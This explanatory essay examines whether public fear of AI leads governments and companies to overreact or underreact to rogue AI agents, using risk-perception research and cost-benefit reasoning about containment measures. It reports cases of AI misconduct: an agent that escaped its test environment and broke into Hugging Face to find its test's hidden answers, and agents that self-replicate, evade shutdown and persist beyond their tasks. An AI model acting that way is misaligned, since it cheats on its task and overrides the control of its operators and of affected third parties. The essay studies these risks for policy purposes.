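# Would public fear of AI cause over-response or under-response to rogue agents?

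## What counts as doing too much or too little about a rogue AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, opening web pages, sending messages and moving files. It chooses each step based on the result of the last. Companies give agents passwords, cloud accounts and internet access because agents can do little without them. A rogue agent is an AI system that takes consequential actions its developers and operators have not authorised and do not control at the time. In July 2026, for instance, an agent that OpenAI was putting through a security test escaped the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026).

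Governments, companies and ordinary people have to decide how strongly to react when an AI agent goes rogue. Some observers expect them to do too little, because the drawbacks of containment are obvious and the harm it prevents is never seen. Others expect them to do too much, because people overreact to dangers they dread and many people now fear AI. Neither prediction means much without a way to tell an excessive response from one that is expensive but justified.

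### Overstepping a task and outliving it

The definition depends only on what an agent does. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on how operators lose control of agents, formalises the same idea. Operators have lost control when the agent executes an action they did not authorise, the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that only considers a forbidden action, or tries one and is blocked, does not count. Investigators can decide this from logs without guessing at motives. The definition also excludes AI that human criminals direct, such as a hacker's tool, because somebody is controlling it, however much damage it does. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI from open sources, makes the same distinction.

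An agent can overstep while pursuing the task somebody gave it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was looking for the hidden answers to its own test, and experts disagreed over whether to call it "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it was not rogue, because it did its assignment, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, even without a malicious goal. Hobbhahn is right under the definition above, since nobody at OpenAI authorised a break-in at another company.

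An agent can also persist beyond its developer's reach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the extreme form "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power, evade shutdown and keep running after their task is over, and no one can switch them all off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how close the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could come to this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to dislodge. METR expected the agents' ability to do so to increase substantially within months.

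Cutting off an overstepping agent's access usually stops it, and the damage depends partly on what that access let it reach. But once an agent has spread beyond the machines it started on and begun to replicate, there is "no single off switch", according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade incidents by how badly they hurt people and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. The border between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level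 events. They warn that without agreed categories, people may raise false alarms over small incidents and also miss the early signs of large ones.

### What anyone can do about it

There is no red button. Powerful AI systems run across many computers at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, so stopping one means choosing among a range of measures. From cheapest to dearest they run roughly like this:

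1. Revoke the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys it acts through. Salesforce's MuleSoft has built a tool with which an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials. The cost is mostly interrupted work.
2. Withdraw the model, so that no agent can run on it. OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Few outsiders miss an unreleased model. Every customer would miss a popular one.
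3. Suspend cloud accounts, or close a whole cloud region, to take away the computers the agent runs on. Other people's websites and payrolls may depend on the same machines.
4. Disconnect networks, so that copies cannot spread or coordinate. At this point most of the people paying had nothing to do with the agent.
5. Halt development, at one company or everywhere. After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI put its largest planned training run of this type on hold and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A general halt would postpone everything useful that better models might have done.

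The order is only rough, since a month's pause at one company would be far less disruptive than a national network outage. Halting development also does little about an agent already on the loose, because it is aimed at preventing the next one.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes further still, to shutting down electric power. That step would probably hurt billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control of its own affairs. Gruetzemacher also doubts that responses would escalate gradually. Anything up to closing a single data centre counts as modest, but an incident too big for that has probably already spread to many places, so the next useful step is likely to be much larger. This makes it hard to find the right level by trial and error, because an error of even one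 step in the middle of the range is very large.

### Two predictions

Over-response means taking measures whose downsides outweigh the harm people could expect them to prevent. Under-response means failing to take measures whose expected benefits outweigh their downsides. Both judgements depend on what people knew at the time.

One reason to expect under-response is that the harm a shutdown causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents. If an official orders a cloud region offline to stop an agent from spreading, clinics could lose access to patient records and shops could be unable to take payments within hours, and reporters could identify the people harmed. If the order saved anyone, those people would not know it. An official who waits will be blamed only if the worst happens, and it probably won't. The head of an AI company faces similar incentives, with customers and competitors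 in place of voters. Gruetzemacher recommends stockpiles and backup systems partly to reduce this reluctance, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

Fear could lead to over-response because a rogue agent is new, hard to control and possibly catastrophic, much like the dangers people dread most. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue that people who are very afraid of such a danger focus on how bad the outcome would be and almost ignore how likely it is. Voters then demand action, and officials take it, more readily if they can claim credit for acting or expect blame for holding back. They concede that most of the literature on risk focuses on the danger of inaction, but they see panic and passivity as two ends of one spectrum and think safeguards are needed against panic too.

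Both predictions are based on the premise that people react to what they can see, but they differ on what people will see when they decide how to respond. People are likely to do too little if they see the outage and too much if they see the runaway machine.

### The yardstick

A measure is worth taking when

C < e × p × L

Here C is the cost of the measure, e is the share of the harm it would prevent, p is the probability that the harm comes if nobody acts, and L is the size of the loss. The break-even probability is the value of p at which cost and expected benefit are equal:

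break-even p = C ÷ (e × L)

If closing a cloud region would cost $2 billion and prevent half of a $100 billion harm, the closure breaks even when the probability of that harm without it is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4%. If the real probability is 1%, the expected benefit is only $0.5 billion, and ordering the closure is an over-response. If it is 10%, the expected benefit is $5 billion, and failing to order the closure is an under-response. How drastic a measure is therefore isn't enough to show whether it is excessive.

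People tend to argue about p, but the other variables can matter as much. The value of e should include only the harm a measure prevents beyond what cheaper measures would already prevent. If revoking credentials would have achieved 40 of those 50 percentage points at almost no cost, the closure adds only 10, and its break-even probability rises from 4% to 20%. If backup systems reduced C, the cost of the closure, to $500 million, the break-even probability would fall to 1%, which is the reasoning behind Gruetzemacher's stockpiles. A measure that calms people also has some value even if it does little to reduce the danger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein would count that as a benefit, though they deny that it should override all other considerations.

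L is the most uncertain of the four. Stix and colleagues found just 12 scenarios in the literature concrete enough to put a dollar figure on, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. The $2 billion closure that prevents half the harm breaks even at a probability of about 13% with the lowest estimate and less than one in 100,000 with the highest. Anyone who enters extinction for L can therefore justify nearly any measure, so p must be strictly the chance that this particular incident leads to that particular loss. Axios notes that many people have for years put the odds of an AI doomsday in double digits, but those odds are for AI as a whole and can't be used as the odds that one misbehaving agent in one cloud region causes it.

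### Panic to some, negligence to others

Reasonable people can disagree widely about p. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give an example from toxicology, where researchers give mice heavy doses and then extrapolate to lightly exposed humans. One researcher may judge a risk to be one in a million and another may judge it a hundred times higher. For rogue agents, we lack even this kind of experimental evidence. Nobody has a long record of past cases to count, and last year's record would be a poor guide because the agents keep getting more capable.

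Two such people would judge the $2 billion closure differently. A network operator who thinks the chance of disaster is 0.5% expects $250 million of benefit and calls the closure panic. A regulator who thinks the chance is 10% expects $5 billion and calls any delay negligence. Both have calculated correctly. They disagree about how likely disaster is, and accusing each other of hysteria or complacency will not settle that.

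Officials may not agree on what kind of event they are facing. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran exercises in which participants played senior US officials during a huge cyberattack. Some blamed China, some blamed terrorists and some blamed a rogue agent, and the three groups wanted responses too different for the government to carry out together.

### Why hindsight misleads

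Judging a response to a rogue AI agent by its outcome works badly and leads to errors in both directions.

In the earlier example, ordering the closure is right when the probability of disaster is 10%. But nine times out of ten no disaster was coming, so a justified closure will usually look like a waste of $2 billion, and an official who wrongly refuses to order it will usually look level-headed. At 1%, refusing is correct, yet one time in a hundred it ends in a $100 billion loss and a public inquiry. When an official acts and nothing happens, the outcome alone cannot show whether the measure worked, the danger was imaginary, or everybody was lucky.

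Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that the US government overreacted to the anthrax letters of 2001, when it spent heavily on protecting against an infection that had killed only a handful of people. But they don't reach a verdict on that single case: "Maybe we just got lucky". Instead, they look for a pattern across dozens of cases, which is sensible if the cases are a fair sample. Theirs are not, because they were mostly chosen to illustrate overreaction.

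The other remedy is to reconstruct what people knew at the time. OpenAI has said that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals before the Hugging Face incident should have triggered an earlier response. But perhaps less hindsight was needed than that implies, because a team had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission weeks before the incident. Following that up would have taken so little effort that even a small chance of serious trouble justified it.

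### Too much in one place, too little in another

A response to a rogue AI agent can be too much and too little at once, because it often has several parts. Zeckhauser and Sunstein observe that people overreact to some risks and virtually ignore others. The same can happen within a single danger, when a misdirected response devotes a lot of effort to one part and neglects a more important one.

A company might overspend on security and still be under-protected if it bought the best filter against prompt injection but didn't warn its agents about ordinary hazards. Much security work on agents guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a matched version that lacked only the suspected cause. Across 108 replications, the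 method reproduced the reported harm 89% of the time. Most of the incidents that had done real-world harm involved no attacker. The agent was doing its job and missed an ordinary hazard, which a filter for injected instructions would not catch. A plain warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models in the study.

Timing can produce the same result. Gruetzemacher notes that containing an agent does not remove it, and that if the authorities lift the containment too early, they face the original problem again. A government that took a network down for a week and then restored it with the copies still in place would have incurred nearly all of C while achieving an e close to zero. Critics could correctly accuse it of doing too much when it shut the network down and too little when it restored it.

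### Who does the responding

A developer can revoke a rogue agent's credentials, withdraw a model, or pause its own training. A cloud provider can suspend accounts, including those of customers with no connection to the developer. A government can order networks down or forbid further development. The public can influence these decisions only indirectly, by voting, complaining, and refusing to buy products.

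These parties also bear different shares of the costs and losses. A developer that pauses a model bears most of the cost, while much of the harm from a rogue agent would fall on strangers. Suppose the developer would bear the whole $2 billion cost of a measure but only a tenth of the $100 billion loss. Its private break-even probability is then 40%, against 4% for everybody combined. If the probability of harm lies between those figures, the developer can neglect the danger and still be right about its own interests. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would narrow the gap. The public is in the opposite position. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that the people demanding protection from environmental risks are often not the people paying for it, so a cost far above the benefit does not trouble them.

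Fear in one of these places therefore may not prompt anyone in another to act. In the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, officials would have had to rely on the owners and operators of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. A frightened public could demand a shutdown when the developer has no interest in ordering one and the government, even if willing, does not know which systems to shut down.

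## Theories that predict overreaction and theories that predict neglect

Theories of overreaction mostly start from how fear affects people's judgement, while theories of neglect mostly start from who pays for precautions and who benefits from them. But several of the psychological mechanisms can produce either error, depending on how likely the danger really is and whether people have already seen an example of it.

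### Dread and the unknown

Ordinary people and experts often disagree about which dangers are serious. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained much of the gap in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Many of the ratings were correlated, so two dimensions could summarise most of them.

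"Dread" covers how uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly, involuntary and unfair a danger seems. "Unknown" covers how new and invisible it is, how slowly its effects appear, and how little scientists understand it. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered more for policy. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely than the public's did.

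A dread risk is a danger that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and so fear more than its expected toll suggests, even if it has never caused an accident. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) lists 15 traits that make a risk more or less acceptable. Most of them count against a rogue agent that copies itself from machine to machine. It is new, man-made, hard to control and hard to understand, the people exposed to it did not volunteer, and the damage might be irreversible. Before the first serious incident, the risk is easier to accept because there is no history of accidents, the harm lies in the future, and nobody can name a victim, but all three could change within a week.

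Strong public concern isn't proof of over-response. Slovic pointed out that people treat accidents as signals of future risk. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because trains are well understood, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause a great deal because it may mean that worse is coming. This inference is sometimes sound. If an agent escapes a test environment and does little damage, people have still learned that agents can escape, so they should raise their estimate of the chance of disaster. Their reaction is excessive only if it goes further than the new estimate justifies.

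### Easy examples and missing ones

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It saves effort and often works, but it misleads people when some dangers are much easier to recall than others of the same size.

Availability can lead to overreaction or neglect, though people usually cite it as a cause of overreaction. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say it "can do either" at the start of an essay about overreaction. People may take too many precautions if they can easily recall an example, but they give the risk too little weight and do nothing if they can't. For rogue agents, that means neglect until something happens and alarm afterwards.

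Fiction can also give people examples of a danger. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided reactor disaster, came out in the same month as the Three Mile Island accident, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein think it helped people picture a catastrophe that had not occurred. Stories about runaway machines may do the same for AI, although a danger that people know mainly from fiction can also seem far-fetched. People worry more about an unlikely danger when they discuss it, even if most of what they hear is credible assurance that it won't happen. An AI company that explains at length why its agents can't escape may therefore prompt its readers to imagine an escape.

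Vivid examples don't always change behaviour. Kuran and Sunstein note that by the late 1980s, after years of saturation coverage of AIDS, a significant share of gay men in the United States were still having unprotected sex. They suggest that desire, group norms and rationalisation were the likely reasons. Businesses that depend on AI agents might likewise hear about every incident and keep using them as before.

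### The same reaction at any probability

Availability distorts people's estimate of how likely a harm is, while probability neglect makes them focus so much on the outcome that they hardly use the estimate. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect probability neglect when an outcome is vivid and arouses strong emotion, and they designed experiments with electric shocks and arsenic to test this. They call the result action bias, a readiness to take precautions that no plausible estimate of the risk would support. In the summer of 2001, news reports of shark attacks led to a public outcry in the United States and eventually to new legislation in Florida, although nobody had reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

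But the same neglect can also lead to doing too little. Suppose voters dread a $100 billion harm and would support spending $1 billion on precautions, whatever its probability. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected harm is only $100 million, and they would support spending ten times that. If the probability is 10%, the expected harm is $10 billion. A $5 billion measure that prevented the harm entirely would then be worth the cost, but these voters would reject it.

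Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that people who neglect probabilities will respond too little to dangers that are in fact likely. They concentrate on overreaction because they assume that fearsome risks usually have extremely low probabilities. That assumption is fair for shark attacks, but for rogue agents it is what people disagree about most, so we can't predict from probability neglect alone whether people will overreact or underreact. Zeckhauser and Sunstein also suggest that strong emotion may cause "payoff neglect", in which people give too little weight to the size of a loss. Someone in that state would be nearly as alarmed by an agent that deleted a company's files as by one that nobody could ever shut down.

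Calculation doesn't fully protect against overreaction either. Even an analyst who feels no fear can overestimate a risk, because risk analysts often make a cautious assumption at every step and the effects multiply. If an estimate is the product of five factors and each is set at twice the best guess, the result is 32 times what the best guesses would give.

Environmental groups wanted US agencies to describe worst cases in environmental impact statements, partly because the groups knew that a frightening scenario would raise public concern. The government at first required this, then adopted a narrower rule, apparently because it expected people to overreact. Under the narrower rule, which the Supreme Court upheld, agencies must consider unlikely outcomes unless they are remote and speculative. A similar rule for AI would not settle much, because the two sides disagree about whether a runaway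 agent is a remote and speculative danger.

### How alarm spreads, and how silence does

One person's bias doesn't determine how a government responds. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues asked why some risks that experts consider minor cause strong public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. They argued that a hazard's effects depend partly on psychological, social and cultural processes, which can amplify or weaken the public's response.

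Kuran and Sunstein describe one such process in detail. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing spread of concern in which each person's alarm makes a danger seem more real to others. It usually starts with a striking event and combines two motives:

- People learn from each other. Someone who knows little about a danger hears that others believe in it and sensibly takes this as evidence. That person then becomes evidence for the next one, even if nobody in the chain has checked anything.
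- People want approval. Once alarm seems to be the normal view, doubters keep quiet or pretend to agree, because disagreeing makes them look callous. Their silence makes the agreement look broader than it is.

Each motive strengthens the other, and the danger comes to mind more easily with every repetition. Activists, journalists, companies and officials can deliberately start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs" and stress that many of them sincerely believe what they say. People with good information of their own are less easily swayed, but few members of the public have such information about rogue agents, because the developers hold the logs.

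Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there before houses were built. In 1978 local newspapers reported frightening stories about residents' health, although the Environmental Protection Agency had found the water safe to drink. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door and later appeared on national television. People who questioned the evidence were accused of joining a cover-up. The state paid to move 239 families, and President Carter later ordered the relocation of 700 more. Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

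Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, credit campaigns that raise alarm with good results, including Superfund, the American ban on the pesticide DDT, and the oil-spill law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. Legislators face far more problems than they can deal with, and opponents of a bill can always ask for more research. Wilson and Fuchs argue that a campaign picks out an issue, pushes the parties to cooperate, and ends the wait for a scientific certainty that may never come. They also consider it reasonable for people to base judgements on remembered harms when they have no better data.

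Kuran and Sunstein agree with Wilson and Fuchs about how cascades work, but they disagree about whether the laws were worth the money. A false alarm at one site can produce a good law if other sites are dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein's account slightly supports Wilson and Fuchs here, because the EPA was already drafting a law on waste sites before the panic began. But for years afterwards Americans ranked such sites as the country's worst environmental problem, above indoor air pollution and pesticides. The alarm seems to have helped more with getting a law through Congress than with deciding how much to spend. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that availability entrepreneurs sometimes do vital work when people privately recognise a problem but won't speak up alone.

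Cascades can also keep people quiet. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "unavailability cascade" for the way doubts become harder to hear as alarm grows. They add in a footnote that the same process can suppress concern about very serious dangers. If engineers at an AI company think talk of rogue agents sounds cranky, one who finds something worrying in the logs may say nothing, and colleagues will take the silence as reassurance. Cascades can also be local, so the public could panic while the people who operate the agents are complacent.

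Slow harms seldom start a cascade. Wilson and Fuchs observe that people underestimate gradual dangers such as industrial emissions because there is no single memorable event. A company that gives its agents slightly more access every month may likewise cause no such event until the access is already dangerous.

### Which mistake will voters punish?

Fear of blame can make officials do too little before a notorious incident and too much after it, even if they judge the danger accurately. Suppose closing a cloud region to stop a rogue agent would halve the chance of a disaster. If voters would blame an official 20 times as much for a disaster as for the outage, closing the region makes political sense when the chance of disaster without closure is above 10%, since 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20) = 0.1. After a notorious incident, voters forgive outages and are furious with anyone who ignored the warning. If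 the ratio rises to 200, the threshold falls to 1%. For a closure that costs $2 billion and a disaster that costs $100 billion, the right ratio is 50 and the right threshold is 4%, which is lower than the official's threshold before the incident and higher than the one after it.

Two of the American cases fit the second half of this pattern. When New York's governor, Hugh Carey, agreed to move the first Love Canal families, he was in a close race for re-election and residents were shouting "You're a murderer!" In 2001 the new Bush administration suspended a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, then accepted the limit after a public outcry, although academics disputed whether the benefits justified the cost.

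This mechanism favours measures that voters can see. An official can get credit for announcing a ban on a model at a press conference, but would get little credit for having power companies replace thousands of old passwords, even though that might do more good.

### Catastrophes too rare to learn from

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the larger problem is neglect. In the "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains from taking more. When societies see the fish disappear, they can learn from it and agree on limits. Wiener (2016) calls the neglect of rare catastrophes "the tragedy of the uncommons" and gives three reasons for it.

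The most obvious reason to expect neglect is unavailability. People have no example to recall, so they underestimate the probability. Another is mass numbing. A million deaths do not feel a million times as bad as one, and may feel less bad than the death of one child with a name and a photograph, so people underestimate the size of the loss. The last is underdeterrence. Courts deter reckless companies by making them pay damages, but a company can't pay more than it has, and a bad enough disaster might leave no court to sue in. A company worth $50 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of harm would pay for at most 5% of the damage.

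The public tends to worry more than experts do about dangers that people have experienced and remember. In the public lecture *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk), Wiener expects the public to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes, a prediction that polls can check. Slovic's work suggests the opposite for rogue AI, because a danger that has never happened can still arouse dread if it is new, uncontrollable and catastrophic.

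Wiener also says that the best argument for precaution is our inability to learn from experience, rather than our uncertainty. This limits how far the theory applies to rogue agents. People can learn from an agent that breaks into one company and then loses its access, because it leaves survivors, logs and lawsuits. After a permanent loss of control, they would have no second attempt. The theory therefore predicts neglect mainly of the most extreme harms, unless people treat small incidents as warning shots, which cause limited harm but reveal that much greater harm is possible.

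Wiener warns, however, that careless precautions can misplace priorities and even create new catastrophic risks. Disconnecting a network to contain an agent might also cut off the people trying to remove the agent.

### Lobbies and rival countries

Some theories predict neglect even if people make no psychological errors. For example, a containment rule might cost five AI developers $400 million each and give 300 million people $10 worth of extra safety each. The total benefit of $3 billion would exceed the total cost of $2 billion, so the rule should pass. But each company would have good reason to spend millions of dollars fighting it, and almost nobody would write to a senator over $10. Most people wouldn't learn about the rule, because studying it would take hours and one vote is very unlikely to change the outcome. Kuran and Sunstein mention this "rational ignorance" as a standard explanation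 of why citizens leave politics to activists.

The companies' advantage depends on the issue having low salience, meaning that people give it little weight against other issues, for instance when they vote. A frightening incident can raise salience enough for public anger to overcome that advantage, even where organised opposition couldn't. Companies also won't always oppose strict rules. A large developer could benefit from an expensive licence that kept small competitors out, so in some cases lobbying could contribute to over-response.

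Countries face a similar problem with each other. Suppose two rivals are deciding whether to pause AI development. Pausing costs a country $5 billion. The two face a 20% chance of a $100 billion harm, which they would share equally, and each pause would prevent 40% of it. One country's pause is worth 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $8 billion to the two together, but only $4 billion to the country that pays for it. Each therefore does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, even though if both paused, each would spend $5 billion and avoid $8 billion in expected harm.

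Competition between countries mainly discourages drastic limits on development. A government that revokes a rogue agent's passwords loses very little ground to its rivals and gets most of the benefit at home. Competition could prevent a joint halt even if every country contained its own incidents properly.

### Attention that fades

In 1972 Anthony Downs, an economist, described how public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages. At first, few people other than its victims notice the problem. Then, as Simonpoli (2023) summarises it, a striking event causes alarm and a determination to fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people discover how much real progress would require. In the fourth, interest gradually declines. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive.

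Downs thought this cycle was most likely when most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the problem stops being exciting. Rogue agents meet the first two conditions, since most people have never had trouble with one and many people and companies benefit from AI. The third is less certain, because each new generation of agents could do something nobody has seen before, and that would start the cycle again.

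Guy Peters and Hogwood (1985) found that government organisations in a policy area changed most during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will make most of their decisions about rogue agents in a short period when fear is high, before anyone has added up the costs. Those decisions are likely to be hasty, and the resulting measures are likely to be neglected a few years later, when they need money and staff. The agencies that survive could preserve an over-response for decades or, if they are well designed, protect people long after the public has lost interest.

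### The argument over AI

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known warning against overreaction to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does great harm by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that a system that behaves badly will fail at unimportant work long before anyone trusts it with important work.

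If they are right, drastic policies to contain an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse". Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce competition, and one flaw in a popular model could affect every product built on it. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. Their examples include early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, and better tools for defending computer networks. Even without public hysteria, calm officials could make the mistake they fear by acting on the wrong theory of what AI is.

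The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of this argument, because OpenAI's agent did its damage during a test, so failing in a test is not always harmless. But OpenAI then paused a major training run, which is roughly the correction that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The incident shows that tests need better containment, but not that agents are beyond control.

They also reject the use of probabilities in AI policy, because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate them. They prefer policies that help no matter whose view turns out to be right. This works well for backup systems and early warnings, but less well in an emergency, when an official has to close a cloud region or leave it open. Either choice implies a view about whether the probability of danger is above or below the break-even point.

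Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), is mainly about people who misuse AI, but it also explains how governments end up choosing the wrong measures. They call a measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens people who aren't responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures tempt governments because the executive can take them alone and most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government finds difficult. The response is therefore likely to be misdirected, with harsh restrictions on developers and badly defended hospitals.

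They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their economic argument but thinks that AI's dangers are abnormal. Thompson believes that extraordinary rules about what companies may sell are justified because AI develops abilities that even its developers did not foresee. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, treats biological threats as the most concrete catastrophic risk. That is a reason to take AI risk seriously in general, but it has little bearing on agents that act without anyone's permission. The neglect theories offer a more direct answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is that a government may be unable to recover if it waits for a rogue agent to demonstrate catastrophic harm.

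### Before and after an incident

For a threat that is autonomous, new and feared, the theories make different predictions.

| Theory | Before a visible incident | After a visible incident | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread and the unknown | People already want strict rules | Demand grows even if the harm was small | People fear rogue agents but don't want strict rules |
| Availability | Little concern, unless fiction supplies examples | Concern jumps, then falls as memories fade | Concern doesn't move with incidents |
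| Probability neglect | Precautions bear little relation to the odds | Precautions grow but still don't track the odds | Precautions rise and fall with the estimated probability |
| Availability cascade | Silence in some groups, alarm in others | Alarm spreads fast and doubters go quiet | Open disagreement continues |
| Fear of blame | Officials wait | Officials quickly take measures that voters can see | Officials do nothing after a notorious incident |
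| Tragedy of the uncommons | Experts worry more than the public, and few prepare | People prepare for a repeat but not for something far worse | The public worries more than experts do |
| Lobbying | Weak rules | Stronger rules while salience is high, then exemptions | Strict rules pass quietly against united industry opposition |
| Competition between states | No country limits its own developers much | Countries contain incidents but don't halt development | One country halts alone |
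| Attention cycle | Little attention | A burst of activity that fades once people see the costs | Attention lasts for years without new incidents |
| Temptation of drastic action | Little investment in resilience | Harsh limits on developers, and still little resilience | Governments fund resilience steadily |

Some of these predictions are compatible. People may tell pollsters that they dread rogue AI and still vote on the price of food, so dread and low salience could both be real. But Wiener's theory and Slovic's conflict on whether the public is more worried than experts before a disaster.

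A burst of activity after an incident would fit almost every theory in the table, so on its own it would be weak evidence for any of them. Better evidence would be whether governments chose measures that stop agents or ones that voters notice, whether small and large dangers got different responses, and whether anyone was still paying for the precautions two years later.

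## Experiments on fear and crisis exercises

### Shocks and arsenic

The argument that frightened people ignore probabilities rests largely on an experiment about electric shocks. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine a study with some chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to get out of it. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some people and a short, painful but harmless shock for others. The chance was either 1% or 99%.

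The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10. Making the outcome 99 times as likely therefore multiplied the payment by 18 for the loss of money and by about 1.4 for the shock.

These people didn't find the shock especially terrible, since they would pay less to avoid an almost certain shock than an almost certain loss of $20. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, but they offered $7, about 70 times as much.

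In an experiment closer to a real policy, Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked 67 Harvard law students for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The students chose from seven amounts, ranging from $0 to "$800 or more". The risk was either one in 100,000 or one in a million. Some students read only that the arsenic could cause cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs.

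| Risk removed | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100), 20 students | $250 ($100), 13 students |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25), 19 students | $212 ($200), 15 students |

Students who read the plain description would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, and the difference was highly significant. Among those who read the vivid description, the size of the risk made no significant difference, and the median student offered more to remove the smaller risk. The vivid wording changed offers almost only for the one-in-a-million risk. If a million people each paid the $212, they would spend $212 million to prevent one cancer. In an earlier version at the University of Chicago, the median offers with the plain wording were $25 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger, while the vivid wording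 gave a median of $100 for both.

The groups were small, with 13 to 20 law students each, and the money was imaginary. The vivid wording may also have led students to think that this cancer was worse than most, which would be a good reason to pay more but wouldn't explain why they stopped caring about the probability.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked students in the same class how much somebody would have to pay them to accept a shock. Anyone who named a low enough price had to go through with it. The median price for a shock that day was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. The researchers had expected that delaying the shock by a year would make students more anxious and raise the price, but the delay had no significant effect. With 70 students, a few of whom demanded enormous sums, the test could have missed a modest difference, but a hundredfold change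 in probability should have produced one large enough to detect.

Anger can have the same effect as fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a 1998 experiment in which Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into basements naturally. People reacted the same way to nuclear waste whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a million, but the difference mattered for radon. Outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, or a 2,000-fold difference when the researchers compared the risks with normal levels to help people judge them. A rogue agent resembles nuclear waste in that a company made it and strangers bear the risk, so officials may not reassure many people by publishing low odds.

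The label on a risk can also affect how much people will pay to avoid it. In another experiment that Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism alone than for insurance against all causes, including terrorism. People might likewise pay more to prevent an outage caused by "rogue AI" than to prevent outages in general.

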